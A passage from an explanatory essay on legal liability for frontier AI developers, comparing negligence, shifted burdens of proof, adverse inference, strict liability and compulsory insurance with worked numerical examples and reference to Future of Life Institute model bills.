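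Time is one such resource. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access any outside tester had before the release in question was between two and three weeks, which is less than the twenty business days the EU's Code suggests. The reviewers also noted that some companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, pay their outside testers. A regulator could instead pay the testers from a levy on developers, so that a developer couldn't choose a lenient tester or stop paying a strict one.

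### Who has to prove it

Suppose 100 people are harmed, and the developers were careless in 60 of the cases. The evidence is clear in half the cases, 30 careless and 20 careful, and unclear in the rest. If the victims must prove carelessness, as they normally must in negligence cases, 30 careless developers pay nothing. If the developers must prove they were careful, all 60 careless ones pay, but so do 20 careful ones.

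The second rule is harsh on those 20, but they can guard against it by keeping their logs, drill results and minutes, which a victim has no way to create. If good records would have cleared most of the careful developers, shifting the burden mainly gives them a reason to keep those records. The rule would be less fair to a developer whose evidence was lost through no fault of its own.

The Future of Life Institute's model bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, takes an intermediate approach. Developers would have to keep records for six years, including logs, test results, incident reports and any decision to release a model despite known risks. If a developer couldn't produce them, the court could draw an adverse inference, meaning it could assume the missing records would have counted against the developer. The bill would shift the burden of proof outright only when a developer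 blames the harm on someone else's changes to its model. The developer would then have to prove that those changes caused the harm.

This would give developers less reason to avoid testing. A developer that never ran a test would have no results to produce, and the court could hold that against it. The bill also covers safeguards that wouldn't work in practice. A stop button wouldn't by itself protect a developer from liability if nobody could realistically use it in time, which would be a problem for developer A, whose executive is absent.

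An adverse inference is less useful when the records exist but are very large. A developer could hand over ten million transcripts, and the victim would need experts, computing power and probably another AI model to find the few relevant ones.

### Strict liability

A legislature could avoid much of this difficulty by making developers pay for the harm their models cause, however careful they were. Courts already apply this rule to some unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) presents a separate model bill that would extend the rule to frontier AI.

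The bill would apply if a model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over twelve months. It would cover developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anyone who published a model's weights would be liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes caused by copies or modified versions. Universities, ordinary users and companies that only deploy a model would be exempt.

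The institute argues that victims can't prove carelessness when a few laboratories hold the evidence, and that frontier AI remains highly risky even with safeguards. Strict liability also gives developers a reason to take precautions that no court would think to ask about. Suppose a developer could prevent $8 million in expected losses by spending $5 million to rewrite an obscure part of its monitor. Under negligence law, it might skip the work because no victim would discover the omission. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for the losses, so doing the work would save it an expected $3 million.

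One objection is that strict liability may deter useful activity. Suppose a model is worth $100 million a year to its customers, beyond what they pay for it, and earns its developer a profit of $20 million. Even with every reasonable precaution, it causes an average of $30 million a year in catastrophic losses. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $10 million a year and might withdraw the model, although its benefits exceed the harm by $90 million. The objection is weaker if the developer could raise its prices to cover the losses, which these customers should be willing to accept, and stronger if most of the benefit goes to people who never pay the developer, such as patients who receive a drug the model helped discover.

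A more serious problem is that a developer can't pay more than it has. Strict liability may give the earlier developer with $100 million in assets less reason to be careful than negligence does. Suppose a precaution costs $800,000 a year and cuts the annual chance of a $5 billion catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. Under strict liability, the precaution saves the developer an average of only $500,000 a year, less than it costs. Under negligence, a careful developer owes nothing, so the precaution saves it the whole expected payment of $1 million a year.

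That advantage exists only if courts can tell careful developers from careless ones, and the institute doubts they can. If they can't, the developer may skip the precaution under either rule.

Strict liability would also leave many cases to negligence law, which the bill expressly preserves. The Tumbler Ridge shooting killed eight people, and the Hugging Face intrusion doesn't seem to have come near any of the bill's thresholds. Victims of a larger disaster would still have to prove that the model caused it. Since carelessness would no longer matter, disputing causation would be the developer's main defence, which would give it more reason to avoid keeping logs that linked its model to the harm. A strict liability law would therefore still need a record-keeping rule.

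Compulsory insurance could make a poor developer take the full loss into account, because its premium would depend on the risk. An insurer would also want to see drill results and coverage figures before setting the price. But the institute itself says that a single failure could cause more harm than any insurer can cover. For harm on that scale, someone has to check the developer's precautions before the model is released, since neither the developer nor its insurer could pay for it afterwards.
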